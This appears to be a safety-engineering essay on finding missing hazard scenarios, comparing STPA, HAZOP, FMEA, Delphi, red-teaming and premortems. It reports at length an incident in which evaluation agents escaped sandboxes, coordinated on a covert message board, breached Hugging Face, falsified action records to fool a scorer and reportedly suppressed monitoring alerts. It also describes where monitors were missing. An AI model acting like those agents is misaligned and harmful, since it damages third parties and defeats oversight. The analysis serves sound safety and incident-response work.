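| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Training and evaluations continued |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
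| July 5 | An alert after agents had overloaded Artifactory, then signs that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual identity-related activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping ExploitGym |
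| July 20 | Stolen login details that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Told Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and went public the next day |

The rebuild of Artifactory wiped the message board as a side effect. On July 8, the day after the restart, agents regained internet access and set up a new board. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13.

The three alerts concerned a network scan, an outage and odd identity activity, which are ordinary security and reliability problems, so they detected coordination between agents only incidentally. The July 19 alert came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on July 13, that alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to make the connection. Hugging Face's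 investigation had already found the network name of OpenAI's package service.

### What the monitors covered

OpenAI already had monitors that examined the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to the technical report, these monitors had focused on the company's internal use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, adds that the monitors also covered many training runs but not the evaluations in this incident.

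The test environment lacked two other safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. In its products, a second model reviews actions that need special permissions, but OpenAI had not extended this check to these tests.

Part of the incident was a listed scenario without a working monitor. OpenAI says the sandbox's controls were meant to address risks including unauthorised network traffic, contact with forbidden destinations, and poor visibility of what a model does on the network. An agent reaching the internet clearly falls under these risks, but the list does not mention cooperation between agents in separate runs. The list may be incomplete, and OpenAI published it after the incident, so it is weaker evidence than a hazard catalogue from before May would be.

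The records also fit the assumption that each run was separate. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so METR had to estimate them. An investigator needs these times to follow a conversation across hundreds of runs, though not to check a single run.

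### Missing scenario or failed triage

OpenAI could have responded late because coordination between runs was missing from its catalogue, or because staff saw the signs and misjudged them.

The July 5 response supports the view that the scenario was missing. Staff recognised that someone had taken control of a server and fixed that problem competently. They removed a login shared by many agents, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI says the leaders of the response were unaware of the board's existence and the significance of the messages. It also says that novel agent behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

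The separate parts of the scenario were familiar. OpenAI had studied reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, for about ten years. It also trained its models to work together on some tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A catalogue could have listed cheating, cooperation and impossible tasks separately and still have omitted what happened when they combined.

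Knowing the system well could even have misled an analyst. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym checks for, but they had read a public paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained each answer. METR found that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores, and an analyst who knew this could reasonably have concluded that agents had nothing to gain.

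The evidence for failed triage comes mostly from the earlier signals. By June 27 responders had identified the message board, so the scenario was no longer unimagined, but they still let the evaluation continue. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises the security team for knowing that agents were exploiting Artifactory but not adding enough monitoring to detect further attempts. OpenAI partly accepts the criticism, writing in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response and in its shorter account that they "should have".

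OpenAI's handling of the hazard on its list helps decide between the two explanations. Its controls were supposed to stop agents from accessing the internet without permission, so nobody needed a new catalogue entry to see that a breach mattered. An internal team saw such breaches in late May, yet evaluations continued. Adding coordination to the list might not have changed that. However, better triage on June 27 could have stopped the evaluation without any change to the list, because responders already knew that agents were using a shared service to move through the network.

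Failed triage therefore explains more of the delay after late May. The missing scenario explains why nobody was watching for messages, and it probably made triage harder too. On-call staff had no entry to consult on the severity of communication between runs or on whom to notify. A network scan could also be explained innocently as part of a hacking test, just as the customer's two refunds for her kettle could be explained by her frequent returns.

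### What the independent investigation adds

METR and Redwood's investigation cannot settle the question of triage. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the training runs in May, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation process. The investigators did obtain two relevant kinds of evidence: a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

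The coordination was visible in the agents' messages and reasoning. Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent described the board in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents", and others recorded that the attack was outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents considered tampering with the record of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The agents showed no apparent interest in disguising their reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning and checked broadly whether each agent was keeping to its task would have had plenty of evidence.

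The investigation also shows why coordination deserves its own catalogue entry. Some agents spoiled their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Someone reviewing one transcript would see an agent cheating on a test, which is common and often minor. They would need to know how many other agents were involved to judge the size of the danger.

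These findings make it less likely that the scenario was too subtle to detect, and more likely that OpenAI lacked monitoring in the right place and a rule for acting on what its staff had found. The main gap in the evidence is May and June, when OpenAI made the most important decisions internally and no outsider examined them.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read the transcripts. They say they could not rule out that it misled them.

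California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, and his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and says this was one of 80 known incidents, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Although these are only allegations, they raise the question of how specifically a company has to foresee harm. It was easy to foresee that a model with hacking skills might escape a test and attack somebody, but much harder to foresee the route through a package service and a message board. If companies are legally required to foresee only the broad category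 of harm, a gap in their detailed scenarios will be a poor defence.

### Monitoring and escalation after the incident

OpenAI's two August documents describe many changes. Some were already in force, while others were still in development.

| Weakness | Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors did not cover the evaluations | Mandatory monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools | In force |
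| Uneven visibility across research systems | A common minimum of monitoring, extra sensors on machines, tripwires, and automatic tests of the controls | Under way |
| A run continued after an alert | Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force |
| No quick way to stop every affected run | Tools to halt runs by type, and an automatic stop if nobody answers an alert | In development |
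| Behaviour that fitted no incident category | Triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, with named teams and clear authority to stop or restart work | In development |
| Evaluations that test only for known problems | Audits that look for new kinds of misbehaviour | Under way |

Monitoring of Astra, the more capable model then in preparation, also has to cover ordinary use with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. It has also restricted network access and strengthened its sandboxes, which reduces the harm an agent can do even if no monitor detects it.

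The pause rule probably matters more than any single detector. On June 27 responders confirmed that the alert was genuine and still let the evaluation run. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert counted as severe. However, the rule will not apply if an alert about an unfamiliar behaviour gets a low severity rating because no escalation trigger describes that behaviour.

The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff cannot resolve in half an hour stops research. Staff may feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or rate them as less severe. OpenAI would need to record how often its teams pause work and how often a dismissed alert later turns out to be real.

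A monitor can also fail because an agent interferes with it. OpenAI's August report warned that models might attack the systems that control them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), citing Bonta's complaint, says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint also mentions a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. An organisation that depends on such monitors needs a separate check, outside the agents' reach, that the monitors are still running.

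### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents openly described what they were doing, and the main July board began late on July 8, more than two days before the breach.

But this is the company's own assessment, made with hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it deliberately improved the monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Their success on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once.

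METR's experience is a reason for caution about using language models to review agents' records. An automated search found signs of faked actions in 96 transcripts, but it missed several other cases, including one by the agent that started the board. In another case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make the deception clear, and METR judged its analysis substantially misleading. These models were analysing a completed incident rather than raising alerts, but triage depends on the same kind of interpretation.

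A day's warning would also have been much shorter than the warning OpenAI had. The internal team's observation in late May came about 46 days before the breach, and the June 27 alert came 14 days before it. Better monitors would have helped only if staff had responded to their alerts faster than they did to those earlier signs.

### How other intrusions came to light

OpenAI's models also entered the websites of several Australian government bodies without permission during training in June 2026. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech news report, describes the most serious case. An experimental model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It could not find the figure, so it gained access to a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. According to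 OpenAI, it did not reach patient records.

OpenAI apologised publicly on September 28, about three months after the intrusions, and admitted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. On October 4, the number of bodies known to be affected rose from four to five. OpenAI also paused training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards are ready.

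The Australian case, like the first message in May, began when an agent could not obtain the information its task required. It did not involve a hacking test, so a catalogue entry for "agents escaping during cyber evaluations" would have missed it. An entry for agents that cannot finish a task by permitted means would cover both. From that entry, engineers would also know to look for repeated failed attempts to get something, followed by the use of a tool for a purpose nobody intended.

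Anthropic began looking for cases of its own only after OpenAI's disclosure and reported some within nine days. The speed suggests that Anthropic already had much of the evidence in its records but had lacked a reason to search for it.

Outside disclosure also helped OpenAI, which could confirm its role in the July attack so quickly only because Hugging Face had already investigated the breach. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Any developer that runs many agents on shared services can therefore add this documented scenario to its catalogue.

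## Finding missing scenarios by structured hazard analysis

An organisation that relies on incident reports learns of a scenario only after it has harmed somebody. Engineers in older safety fields look for scenarios earlier, by describing a system part by part and asking the same fixed questions about every part, including questions nobody would raise in an open discussion. If the retailer's staff are asked what could go wrong with refunds, they will think of fraud. If they also have to write down what happens when a refund order gets no reply, they have a good chance of finding the repeated refund.

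According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, any structured hazard analysis method needs a model of the system, a theory of how problems arise and a search procedure. Methods differ in all three, so they can produce different scenarios from the same system.

### Guide words applied to intended functions

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for process plants. The team writes down a step's intended function, then applies guide words such as "no" and "more" to the step. For every deviation that could really happen, it records the causes, consequences, any existing safeguards and the action needed.

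Suppose the retailer's staff describe the intended function of "issue refund" as "pay the customer the price of the returned goods, once". The table shows scenarios that some common guide words could produce from this description.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Sign to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets nothing | The refund order never arrives | Accepted return with no payment after a day |
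| More | The customer gets too much | Wrong amount, or the same order sent twice | Refunds exceed the price paid |
| Less | The customer gets too little | The agent deducts a discount twice | Refund below the price paid |
| Reverse | The retailer charges the customer | Wrong type of transaction | Charge with no matching purchase |
| Other than | Somebody else gets the money | Wrong account number | Refund to a card not used for the purchase |
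| Early | The money goes out before the goods come back | The agent accepts a tracking number as proof of return | Refund with no record of the goods arriving |

The result depends on how the team words the function. The guide word "more" mainly suggests a wrong amount unless the function's description includes "once", which makes a second payment an obvious deviation too. A guide word also doesn't supply the cause, so someone on the team has to know that the agent's software resends an order after a time-out.

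### Ways for each component to fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the system's components rather than its functions. For each component, they write down the ways it can fail and trace how each failure affects neighbouring components and the whole system. They usually also rate how serious and how likely each failure is.

| Component | Way of failing | Immediate effect | Effect on the retailer or customer |
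|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Misreads the order number | Refund goes against the wrong purchase | Accounts no longer match |
| Network | Loses a confirmation | Agent's software times out and resends the order | Customer gets the money twice |
| Payment service | Stops responding | Refund orders pile up | Customers wait for their money |
| Log | Drops an entry | Refund leaves no record | Staff cannot investigate a complaint |

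The analyst will find the repeated refund in the network row if they trace the effect far enough. If they stop at "agent's software times out", they will probably class the failure as a minor delay.

FMEA is much weaker at finding hazards that arise when no component fails. Suppose the agent's software waits 30 seconds for a confirmation before paying again, while the payment service is specified to send one within 60. On a busy day the confirmation takes 40 seconds, and the customer gets the money twice. Both components have met their specifications, so there is no failure to enter in the table. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a real example from Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The devices worked as intended when the cars moved on a ferry, but the disabled cars blocked the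 ferries until tow trucks removed them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects to using FMEA as the main method for AI systems, because it was built for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and the same failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. Wisakanto and colleagues add that analysts cannot divide a neural network into small mechanical parts, as they can a power grid. Koessler and Schuett left techniques designed for hardware reliability out of their review, although they note that other researchers have adapted both FMEA and HAZOP to AI. For the retailer, FMEA is still useful for the network, the log and the payment service, but much less so for the language model, which has to remain a single row or a few in the analysis.

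### Control actions and the four questions

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas explain accidents as failures to control a system adequately, whether or not any component is broken. The analysis has four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. The retailer's might be losing money and leaving customers without money they are owed. From these they derive hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions:

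- H1: the retailer has paid out more on a purchase than it owes.
- H2: the retailer owes a customer a refund and has not paid it.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The finance manager sets the agent's refund limit, the agent sends refund orders to the payment service, and the payment service moves the money. These are control actions. Feedback travels in the opposite direction. The payment service sends confirmations to the agent, and the finance manager receives a monthly report.

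Analysts then ask four questions about each control action to find circumstances that would make it unsafe. The table applies these questions to the refund order.

| Could it be unsafe if the agent… | Circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| does not send the order? | The shop has accepted the return and the customer has no refund yet | H2 |
| sends the order, or sends it with the wrong content? | The customer already has the refund for that purchase; the amount is more than the price | H1 |
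| sends it too early, too late or out of sequence? | The goods have not come back; the result of an earlier order is still unknown | H1 |
| continues it for too long or stops too soon? | Does not apply, because a refund order has no duration | None |

An analyst can find the repeated refund through either the question about sending the order or the one about timing. The analyst could still write "the amount is more than the price" and move on, as with the guide word "more". STPA makes this less likely because every entry has to state its circumstances, which Leveson and Thomas say include previous actions. The analyst therefore has to consider when an order for the correct amount would be unsafe, and "after another one" is a natural answer.

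The circumstances must describe what is true, not what the agent believes. For example, "the customer already has the refund" belongs in this table, but "the agent wrongly believes that the payment failed" is a cause, which comes later in the analysis.

Analysts must list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work when needed. Under this rule, the retailer's staff would have had to list the repeated refund even while a clerk still approved every payment.

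The same questions apply to people. For OpenAI's responders in the summer of 2026, one control action was to pause the evaluation. The first question is when it would be unsafe not to pause. The question about duration is also useful, because a pause can end too soon. An analyst using it before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July would have had to ask when restarting would be unsafe, though the answer would still have depended on what staff knew about the message board.

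### From an unsafe action to a monitor

In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. These causal accounts are called loss scenarios. Falzone and Treynor Sloss use four types, which the retailer could apply to the repeated refund as follows:

- The agent behaves wrongly: its software treats every time-out as a failed payment.
- The agent gets wrong feedback or none: the confirmation is lost or late.
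- The payment service never receives the order: the first order disappears on the way.
- The payment service behaves wrongly: it pays every order it receives without checking for repeats.

The agent cannot distinguish a lost refund order from a lost confirmation, because it receives no reply in either case. It should resend the order only if the order itself was lost. A better language model would not solve this, because the agent lacks the information it needs. The retailer could number each refund so that the payment service recognises a repeat and pays only once.

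The retailer would still need a monitor in case that fix failed. The safety requirement is that the agent must not order a payment the customer has already received. Two payments for one purchase would indicate a violation. To detect this, the retailer has to keep the purchase number, the time-outs and the payment service's record of each payment. The alert should go to the engineer in charge of the retry rule, with triage criteria based on how many customers are affected and whether the fault is still active.

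A hazard can last for some time before any loss occurs, which gives staff an opportunity to act. In a USENIX article, Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a Google outage from 2021. Google had software that reduced a service's quota of computing resources if the service was using less than its share. Incorrect data made the software calculate far too small a quota for a critical service. As a precaution, the software held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of it. The quota then fell and caused a significant outage, which one alert about the pending change might have prevented.

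The retailer's equivalent is a refund order whose outcome is unknown. If the software sent the order again after 30 seconds, an alert would come too late, so the retailer would also have to delay the retry until the payment service responded.

### Interactions missing from the diagram

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". This is plausible, because an action either happens or doesn't, and one that happens can be wrong only in its content, timing or duration. Google's slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, go further and describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

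The second claim does not follow from the first. The four questions cover every way a listed action can be unsafe, but analysts take the list of actions from the diagram. If the retailer's diagram omits the gift-card service, staff can achieve method completeness and still have no row for issuing a gift card twice. HAZOP has the same limitation with process steps, and FMEA with components.

The OpenAI incident shows how serious an omission from the diagram can be. If an analyst had drawn each agent in its own sandbox, with the package service supplying software to it, the diagram would have had no arrow from one agent to another, and the questions would have produced nothing about coordination. Analysts would have needed to notice that agents could write to the package service as well as read from it.

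Later steps of the analysis can make up for some earlier mistakes, but only if the interaction involved is somewhere in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will usually find the same scenarios in the next step. An unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards can also reveal a missing hazard. Suppose a customer returns a kettle she was given, and the agent sends the refund notice to the friend who bought it. This falls under neither H1 nor H2, so staff should consider adding a hazard about disclosure.

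The retailer can check the diagram against its telemetry. Staff could list every service that the agent's software contacted in the past month and look for each one in the diagram. A monitor could then raise an alert whenever the agent contacted a service missing from it, which would mean that the analysis no longer covered the whole system. The monitor would miss interactions that leave no record, such as two clerks agreeing by phone to override a limit.

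### Starting from the properties of an AI system

A developer of a general-purpose model can't draw a control structure for every future customer. Wisakanto and colleagues propose aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which starts instead from an organised list of the AI system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). Assessors work through the list and relate these aspects to the areas of society that could suffer harm. They then model the paths forwards from aspects to harms and backwards from harms to what might produce them.

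For the retailer's agent, planning a series of steps is a capability, knowing the refund policy is domain knowledge, and permission to move money is an affordance. Pairing that permission with financial harm to the retailer leads an assessor to ask how the agent could pay out too much. The assessor would still need to examine the connection to the payment service to find the lost confirmation.

The approach is better suited to questions that begin with the model, such as what a system that understands chemistry could do if a customer gave it access to a laboratory. It can't cover every combination, since a hypothetical list of 20 capabilities, 15 knowledge domains, 10 affordances and 12 areas of harm would give 36,000. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore describe their method as sampling neighbouring hazards. Assessors who choose the samples can leave gaps, but with a written list of aspects,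 a reviewer can at least see which aspects they skipped.

Heidy Khlaaf's framework in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* narrows the search by limiting the conditions it has to cover. It borrows from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks without such limits. Each intended application therefore needs its own assessment, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

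The framework describes the conditions under five headings. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer.

| Heading | Example question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Application | What can go wrong in retail refunds that would not matter in a chatbot for recipes? |
| Users and other people involved | What is the clerk who reviews a refund expected to notice? |
| Vector (the data, model, software and interfaces through which harm can arise) | What happens if the payment service's interface gives no answer? |
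| Protected characteristics | Do customers who write in another language get the same refunds? |
| Assets | How much money can the agent move in an hour? |

Assessors have to consider every heading, even if they see no risk there, so the framework also works as a set of prompts. The vector heading leads them fairly directly to the lost confirmation.

The stated conditions also help with monitoring. If the retailer has assessed its agent only for a payment service that responds within 30 seconds, it can raise an alert when responses take longer and suspend refunds until the service recovers. This would prevent most duplicate refunds during a long outage, even if nobody had anticipated them, but not the occasional duplicate caused by a lost confirmation on a normal day.

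### Evidence that structured methods find more

The best-known result for software comes from a 2021 pilot at Google. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. They identified defects and concluded that doing the same analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

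That is a good return if the judgement is right, because a single major outage at Google could easily cost more than the pilot did. But people inside the company made that judgement when they already knew which defects had mattered. The result also depends on the total number of incidents, since preventing four out of five would be remarkable but preventing four out of fifty would be modest. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that later analyses took engineer-weeks each and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios. The impacts of these scenarios varied widely, so their number alone is a poor measure of how much harm the analyses prevented.

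Mylius also applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the outline had not made explicit. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. His exercise shows that STPA can produce relevant scenarios for advanced AI, but not how many of them a good team would miss without it.

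Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim for STPA, saying in their handbook that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios that fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar techniques found, and many more. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Hiding a known accident is a good test because it shows whether a method can find a scenario that really happens. However, Leveson invented STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons.

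Other comparisons are less one-sided. In a controlled experiment, 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three safety-critical systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. STPA led these beginners to more software safety requirements but took them longer. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same car collision-avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. Neither comparison involved a modern AI agent, and finding more requirements doesn't necessarily mean finding the important ones.

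Structured analysis has a convincing advantage over unstructured discussion because it makes people examine parts of a system they would otherwise skip. The evidence that STPA is better than other structured methods is weaker. Koessler and Schuett rated it "encouraged", the lowest of their three positive ratings. The main reason to use STPA on AI agents is that many agent failures, like the repeated refund, come from interactions and missing feedback, which STPA addresses directly.

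### Cost and the use of language models

For a control structure with 30 control actions, analysts must write 120 answers to the four questions, and many answers contain several sets of circumstances, each with its own possible causes. Mylius suggests following up only the unsafe actions that could lead to the losses that matter most. This saves work in the later steps, but analysts still need the full diagram.

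The need for skill is harder to reduce. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes the company's attempts to train its engineers in STPA. A typical Google control structure has 10 to 15 boxes, and choosing the right level of detail was hard to teach in a two-day workshop. When Google offered a three-day course on the whole method, it filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed the course but did not then try STPA on their own systems.

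The analysis also depends on who does it, especially in the step of inventing loss scenarios. Thomas (2023) proposed a more formal version of that step to help newcomers who get stuck, reduce differences between analysts and make gaps easier to find.

A smaller organisation can get some of the benefit just by drawing the diagram. Holthaus reports that Google's trainers often found missing or inadequate feedback while still drawing it, in one case with only four boxes. The retailer's staff could draw a four-box diagram of their own in an afternoon and check whether each controller receives the information it needs for its decisions. They would see that the agent has no way to check whether an unanswered order went through.

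Language models could reduce the work of filling in the tables. Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it divides a large problem into small, well-defined tasks and links each result to the hazard it came from, so a person can check it, but he gives no measurements to support this. For the related task of writing arguments that a system is safe, he cites researchers who regard the use of language models as experimental until there is evidence that it works.

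A useful test would give a model descriptions of systems whose accidents it could not have read about, then count how many of the accidents' causes it found and how many implausible ones it added. Implausible entries matter because somebody has to review them, and a model can produce hundreds in minutes. Fluent entries in every cell may also make a table look more thorough than it is.

A language model would probably suggest duplicate payment as a hazard if the retailer gave it the four questions about a refund order. It could also answer the questions again, with little staff effort, whenever the diagram changed. But if its input didn't mention that the agent can issue gift cards, the model would have no basis for suggesting that one might be issued twice. The retailer should therefore use the staff time it saves to check the diagram with the people who run the system.

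## Finding missing scenarios by expert elicitation and red-teaming

The retailer's clerks know which refunds customers complain about, its engineers know when the agent's software resends an order, and its accountants know which payments don't match a purchase. Together they know enough to describe the repeated refund, but they may never combine those facts in a meeting to "discuss AI risks". Their contributions depend on whether they write before they talk, who else takes part and how the organiser words the question. Red-teamers also test the system itself, and their results depend on the instructions they receive.

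### Listing alone, then in anonymous rounds

If the first speaker in a group discussion mentions fraud, the next few comments will probably be about fraud too. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually. A simple remedy is for everyone to write a list alone before anyone speaks, then take turns reading out one item until the lists run out. Writing several causes also helps people allow for what a list omits, as the fault-tree studies found with managers.

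Discussion is still useful afterwards, because the parts of a scenario may be on different lists. A clerk might write "customer says we paid her twice" and an engineer might write "software resends after a time-out", and someone has to see both entries to connect them.

People may hold back even in writing if colleagues will see their names. The clerk may not want to tell the head of engineering that the retry rule is faulty. In the Delphi technique, participants give their judgements anonymously over several rounds, and a facilitator reports the results of each round to the group. The retailer could use three rounds:

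1. Each participant answers an open question, such as "How could the agent cost us or a customer money?", without seeing the existing catalogue.
2. The facilitator merges duplicates, removes names and sends everyone the full list, including items that only one person mentioned. Participants add any scenarios the list brings to mind and give reasons for doubting others.
3. Participants rate how likely and how serious each scenario is, look at the spread of ratings and revise their own if they wish.

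Koessler and Schuett gave Delphi and two other techniques their highest rating, but they present Delphi mainly as a way to collate forecasts of how likely events are. If it is used only for that, experts could closely agree on the probability of each of the retailer's four entries without anyone mentioning a fifth. The open first round is therefore essential for finding missing scenarios.

Agreement is also less useful for a list than for a forecast. Suppose nine of ten participants rate a lost confirmation as implausible because they have never seen the retry setting. If the facilitator drops the scenarios with the lowest average ratings, the list loses the scenario the retailer most needed. It would be safer to keep a scenario until somebody shows that it can't happen, for example by disconnecting the network during a test refund.

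### Who takes part

Adding people helps most if they know different things. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of thinking of a scenario. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them will list it is 67%. If all five have the same training, so that either all of them would think of it or none would, the chance is still 20%. Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes.

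Red teams for language models often draw on a narrow range of people. None of the 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. Red-teamers can also be new to the work. More than half of the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025) had worked in red-teaming for less than a year. Both samples are too small to show what is typical of the field.

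People a system might harm can recognise problems its developers overlook. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice from employers. In sessions of 120 to 150 minutes, participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination to find ways to elicit biased replies from language models. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, so outsiders judging alone might have passed some of those conversations as harmless.

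All 20 participants in Kim and colleagues' study belonged to the affected group, so the study can't show how many of the failures a team of outsiders would have missed. Testing this directly would mean giving differently composed teams the same system and the same amount of time, then counting the distinct failures each team found. The work also affected the participants, who reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a greater sense of agency. The researchers had excluded seven applicants beforehand because a screening test suggested the material might harm them.

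For the retailer, the affected people include customers waiting for money and clerks who handle their complaints. They can identify missing scenarios without knowing how a language model works. For example, a customer who says "I never know whether my refund went through, so I ask again" has identified another way to trigger a second payment.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* describes the procedure that Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member, working alone, writes down possible reasons, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen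 the plan.

Klein cited only one study, published in 1989 by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. As Collins points out, Klein misreported the result as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons *correctly*. A team that would have listed ten reasons might list 13 in a premortem, but the three extra reasons could all be variants of fraud.

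Several later tests measured confidence instead. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza. According to Collins, imagining failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. In an experiment with 53 students, Keysor and colleagues found that imagining failure also lowered confidence more than imagining success did. Lower confidence may lead a team to keep searching, but these results don't show that the team will find what it missed.

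The most relevant test used a historical project in which the researchers knew which risks the planners had missed. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Collins reports that, compared with brainstorming teams, premortem teams found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible, and were better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the original project.

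That is encouraging evidence for finding missing scenarios, but 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, and the result comes from one plan. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's thesis on this research, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The study compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming, so if the premortem teams followed Klein's procedure, part of their advantage may have come from writing alone first.

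A premortem can also draw people's attention away from their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results or their own success at health goals and word puzzles. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were judging their own prospects, not a shared technical system, but the retailer's engineers might similarly list "payment service goes down" before "we set the retry rule wrongly". The organiser could ask each person for at least one cause that their own team controls.

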